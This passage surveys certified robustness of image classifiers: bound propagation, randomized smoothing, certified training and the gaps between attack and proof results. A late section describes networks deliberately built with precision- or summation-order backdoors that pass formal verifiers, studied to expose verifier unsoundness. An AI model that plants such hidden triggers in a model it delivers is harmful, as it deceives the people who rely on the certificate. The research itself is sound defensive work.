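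Linear bounds can also be too loose. If the constant in the example were 2.5 instead of 3.5, the lowest margin would be 0.5, but the linear bound would be −0.5. The network would be robust, but the bound would not prove it, and a verifier would have to split the problem into cases to find a proof.

With the constant at 3.5, the nearest error is 1.75 away. Intervals certify only 0.875, and the linear relaxation certifies about 1.17. Tjeng and colleagues found a similar shortfall on small MNIST networks when they compared several incomplete verifiers with exact minimum distortions, averaged over 100 images. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best certified distance was less than half the true one. They give the example of a network that is robust at ε = 0.1 but that these methods could verify only up to 0.05. The shortfall grew with network depth.

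### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier instead of bounding the original one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if the top label has a probability p above 1/2, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of

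$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a finite sample and uses a cautious lower bound. That bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α, often 0.1%, so a test on 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

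The sample size also limits the radius that can be certified. If all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the formula certifies a distance of about 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.1%. With 100,000 copies, it certifies about 0.95. Classifying that many copies takes a lot of computation for one picture, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) looks for a faster method that can run on devices as small as a Raspberry Pi.

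Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so the network's internal structure does not matter. Li and colleagues' survey lists smoothing as scaling to ImageNet, linear bounds to Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version), and complete verifiers to CIFAR-10.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so someone who deploys the original network without the noise has no guarantee. For the same reason, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy and the original network's accuracy under PGD are not lower and upper bounds on the same classifier's robust accuracy.

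### Missed errors and loose proofs

Suppose a network keeps 60.78% accuracy under PGD, and a proof method certifies 37.51%. The gap of about 23 points consists of images on which PGD missed an error and robust images that the bounds were too loose to certify. The two figures don't determine how many there are of each.

Tjeng and colleagues give the exact results needed to separate the two groups for five MNIST networks, including the one just described. The certified accuracies in this table come from the best proof methods before theirs.

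| Network | ε | Certified | Under PGD | Gap from missed errors | Gap from loose proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.89% | 0.27 points | 1.44 points |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 82.50% | 90.46% | 1.14 points | 6.82 points |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 64.97% | 77.30% | 3.09 points | 9.24 points |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 37.51% | 60.78% | 9.76 points | 13.51 points |
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.97% | 0.71 points | 5.67 points |

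Loose proofs account for most of the gap in every row, but their share ranges from 58% to 89%, so a tester can't apply a typical share from these networks to another one. The share would also change with a better attack or proof method, even if the network stayed the same.

A narrow gap between the certified bound and the attack result limits how many errors the attack could have missed, even when the exact robust accuracy is unknown. If a valid proof certifies 94.18% of the pictures and an attack leaves 95.89% correctly classified, the attack has missed errors on at most 1.71% of the pictures.

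### CIFAR-10 results for one network and for two

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are upper and lower bounds on the same robust accuracy only if both describe the same network. For a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, Tjeng and colleagues report 60.86% accuracy without an attack and 51.77% under PGD. An earlier proof method had certified 46.41%. Their solver certified 49.80% and found adversarial examples that lowered the upper bound to 50.16%. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for 1.61% to 1.97% of the images. The other 3.4 to 3.8 points of the original 5.36-point gap came from the looseness of the earlier proofs.

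At ε = 8/255, their larger CIFAR-10 network had 23.48% accuracy under PGD and 22.40% certified accuracy, a gap of about one point. At the same ε, RobustBench lists a different network with 68.94% accuracy under the strongest attack known against it. That is more than 46 points above the first network's certified accuracy, but most of that gap comes from differences between the networks. The first network classifies only 27.07% of unperturbed images correctly, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed that.

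These certified networks date from 2018, and newer training methods offer better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. But De Palma (2026) writes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the best certifiable networks still have a worse trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy than networks trained only to resist attacks.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) certifies CIFAR-10 networks with fast linear bounds and reports each network's accuracy under attack as an upper limit on what a complete verifier could certify. A tester can use the gap between certified accuracy and this limit to decide whether slower verification is worthwhile. If the gap is half a percentage point, a complete verifier can add at most that much.

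Smoothed classifiers can have much higher ordinary accuracy, but their certificates are hard to compare with these. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that radius cannot be ℓ∞, because changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

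If the radius is an ℓ2 distance on that scale, it can be converted to a limit on the change per number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by at most ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most √3072 × ε, or about 55ε. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.75 would then cover every change of up to about 3.4/255 per number, which includes ε = 2/255 but not 8/255. Covering 8/255 this way would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

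The same work reports 8.52% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. This radius is 8σ, but the standard formula with 100,000 samples can certify at most 3.8σ. The certificates must therefore rely on a different argument or a different scale, so the conversion to 3.4/255 is tentative.

### Training for provable bounds

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the points PGD finds, which is a lower bound on the highest loss in each ball. Certified training, in its original form, minimises an upper bound computed by interval propagation, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. This can raise both the network's robustness and the proof method's success rate.

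Tjeng and colleagues tested two 4,804-unit MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The networks show the effect clearly because they have the same architecture but differ in training.

| Training | Without attack | Under PGD | Certified by the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD examples | 99.04% | 95.90% | 92.79% |
| On provable bounds | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |

The two networks look equally robust if judged by PGD alone. Training the second on provable bounds narrowed the gap between its PGD accuracy and its certified bound to 0.27 points, compared with 3.11 for the first, and its ordinary accuracy was 0.93 points lower. The smaller gap does not show that the second network is more robust. The solver left some pictures undecided for the first network, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 95.79%.

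Training on interval bounds reduces ordinary accuracy more on harder datasets, as the two CIFAR-10 networks above suggest. One reason is that the intervals overstate what an attacker can do. In the two-input example, the lowest margin is 1.5, but training on the interval bound would treat it as −0.5 and change the weights to fix an error that does not exist.

De Palma reports that plain intervals have worked best for training, although they are the loosest bounds. He attributes this to their smoothness and continuity, which make the loss easier to minimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* adds that training on intervals makes the intervals tighter as they pass through the network, whereas training on other bounds does not.

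Newer methods mix the two losses. In the version that De Palma builds on, the training loss uses a weighted average of the margin at the point PGD found and the interval bound:

$$(1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,m_{\text{interval}}$$

Here α is a weight, unrelated to the failure probability in smoothing. If PGD finds the lowest margin in the two-input example, 1.5, and α is 0.25, the weighted average is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is the original form of certified training. The average is a valid bound only when α = 1, so for smaller α a low training loss does not prove robustness. A verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound, must prove it after training.

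Both 2026 methods also use a teacher, a network with the same architecture that has already gone through adversarial training. De Palma trains the new network to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* instead attacks the new network and trains it to give the attacked picture the same output probabilities that the teacher gives the original. In a like-for-like comparison, matching probabilities raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over matching hidden values.

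The teacher is meant to recover some of the ordinary accuracy that certified training loses. The proof does not depend on the teacher, so a weak one could make the new network worse but could not make a certificate false.

### Network sizes in the 2025 competition

Complete verifiers now attempt much larger networks than those in the tables above. Kaulen and colleagues list the problems in the 2025 verification competition, in which seven programs took part. Several appear here with the number of parameters (the values that training sets) and the number of inputs that can vary.

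| Problem | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| MNIST and two colour-picture datasets, fully connected networks | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
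| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The organisers set these sizes, and a verifier may have left many of the problems undecided. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. VGG-16 and the vision transformers appeared only in the extended track, which was for problems that fewer than half the teams had voted to include in the regular track. Four of the seven programs competed on VGG-16.

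The success rate on these problems would not carry over to ordinary test images either, because the organisers' sets exclude many easy cases. For the vision transformers, the designers removed most images that PGD could break and those that a fast linear bound could prove robust. They drew 100 images per network from the rest, with a time limit of 100 seconds each. Almost all of the problems are therefore images that neither PGD nor the linear bound could settle, and a complete verifier is most useful on these.

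For CIFAR-100, the designers also removed images that the fast bound could settle, but deliberately kept some with adversarial examples, which make up about 18% of the set. Because that figure results from their selection, it does not estimate how many robust-looking images have errors.

### CLEVER as an estimate between the bounds

When a network is too large for a useful proof, a tester may settle for CLEVER, which divides the margin by an estimate of the steepest slope instead of a proven upper bound on that slope.

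On the two-input network, CLEVER would find the exact distance to the nearest error. The absolute values of the margin's two slopes add up to 2 in three quarters of any ball around the original input, so a few random samples would find this value. Dividing the margin of 3.5 by 2 gives the correct distance, 1.75. Intervals certified only half of that. A tester who wanted the most accurate number for this network and didn't need a guarantee would choose CLEVER.

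This estimate fails on Goodfellow's rounding example, from *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. If the two-input network first rounds its inputs to a few hundred levels, the nearest error barely moves, but the sampled slopes are all zero. The estimate then divides 3.5 by zero, which puts no limit on the safe distance.

The defence mentioned earlier from *On Extensions of CLEVER*, taking more random samples, does not help here because the rounding masks the gradient almost everywhere. The paper also proposes computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent, as attackers do, which restores the correct estimate in the example. But the tester has to know which operation hides the gradient, and training can produce misleading gradients without any such operation.

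Agreement between CLEVER and PGD adds little confidence, since the same misleading gradients can affect both. CLEVER also can't replace the upper or lower bound on the minimum distortion, because its score can lie above or below the true value.

### Rounding errors at the edge of the certified ball

Proof methods usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples inside certified balls that exist only because of rounding. For a linear classifier with two classes, weights w and constant b, the exact ℓ2 distance to the nearest error is

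$$R = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The computed value of R can be slightly too large. The attack moves the picture by this distance toward the nearest point on the boundary, then tries thousands of neighbouring points that differ only in the last digits. It succeeds if the classifier mislabels a point within the computed R of the original picture.

Rounding can also affect the computed distance, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. The lenient count uses the distance computed by ordinary software. The strict count uses an upper bound on the true distance, so rounding cannot produce a success. If the certificates were correct, both counts would be zero, apart from the small failure rate that smoothing permits.

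| Certified classifier | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, bound-propagation verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| Smoothed classifier, α = 0.1% | up to 21.11% | not tested |

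These success rates don't mean that 15.83% of ordinary certificates are false. For the networks in the third and fourth rows, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example, then asked the verifier to certify a ball whose radius was exactly the distance to that example. The example was therefore always at the edge of the ball, where a tiny rounding error is enough to make the certificate false. In one MNIST case with a linear classifier, the rounding error was in the 13th decimal place. A test at a fixed ε would rarely include an image whose nearest adversarial example lies that close to the edge.

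Subtracting a small safety margin from every certified distance would remove most such cases, but no fixed margin is always enough. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers where, with inputs of 3.3 billion, the computed distance was wrong by as much as 1,000. Image networks do not receive inputs like that, but the example shows that a margin chosen for one model can be too small for another.

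They address this by applying interval arithmetic to the rounding itself. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and reports the lower limit of the certified distance. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success to zero under both counts. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the same problem for slope-bound certificates, using image networks with eight to twelve hidden layers.

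### Networks built to mislead a verifier

A network's designer can make rounding errors matter even far from the edge of the ball. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks that caused numerical errors in a complete verifier's solver, and the verifier then certified a network with a planted backdoor. They proposed making tiny random changes to the weights to disrupt the exact cancellations this attack needs, but expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

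*No Soundness in the Real World* repeated this test with a range of verifiers. Of the eight configurations that produced a result, three missed the backdoor, and all three use an optimisation solver. The other five, which detected it, propagate bounds and allow for rounding as they go.

The 2025 study then built backdoors that such verifiers also miss. A verifier can bound the network's exact mathematical output correctly even though the program that people run produces a different one. For example, adding from left to right,

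$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

gives 1 in exact or 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0, because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴. A single unit can compute this sum and so detect the precision in use. The researchers added such a unit to an MNIST network and connected it so that one result left the network's answers alone and the other changed them. Accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

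Other backdoors depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. That order varies with the hardware, the software library and how many pictures the computer processes together. One network, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had 0.11% accuracy when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

The researchers tested four of these backdoored networks on ten verifier configurations, using the first 100 MNIST test images. All ten configurations missed the precision backdoor. Of the three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, no configuration missed the first, six missed the second, and all ten missed the third. The third is the least practical, since none of the eight computing environments they tested activated it.

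These networks were deliberately constructed with weights in the millions, and they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such hidden behaviour. In an ordinary network, adding the same numbers in a different order usually changes the scores very slightly, which matters only when the margin is close to zero. The results are more serious for someone who receives a network from an untrusted source, because the certificate may be mathematically correct and still not hold for the program as it runs.

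An attack that queries the deployed program avoids this weakness, since any adversarial example it finds is an error of that program. To avoid it too, a verifier would have to know the precision, rounding rules and order of every addition. The study proves that interval bounds remain valid if they follow the same fixed order of additions as the deployed network and account for its rounding, but it does not provide a practical verifier that does this. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit.

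### Perturbations outside the certificate

Even a certificate with no numerical flaw covers only the perturbations it specifies. A proof for ε = 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm does not apply when one pixel changes from black to white, or when the picture rotates by a few degrees. Each kind of change needs its own proof, and the 2025 competition included problems in which the allowed changes were small camera movements or shearing of a handwritten digit.

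*FocusBranch* proves robustness when an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. An MNIST picture has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels, so checking each set separately is impractical. The verifier bounds many sets together and splits a group only when the bound fails. At the five-pixel limit, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier method. Both methods were tested on the same networks, so the additional certificates came entirely from better proofs.
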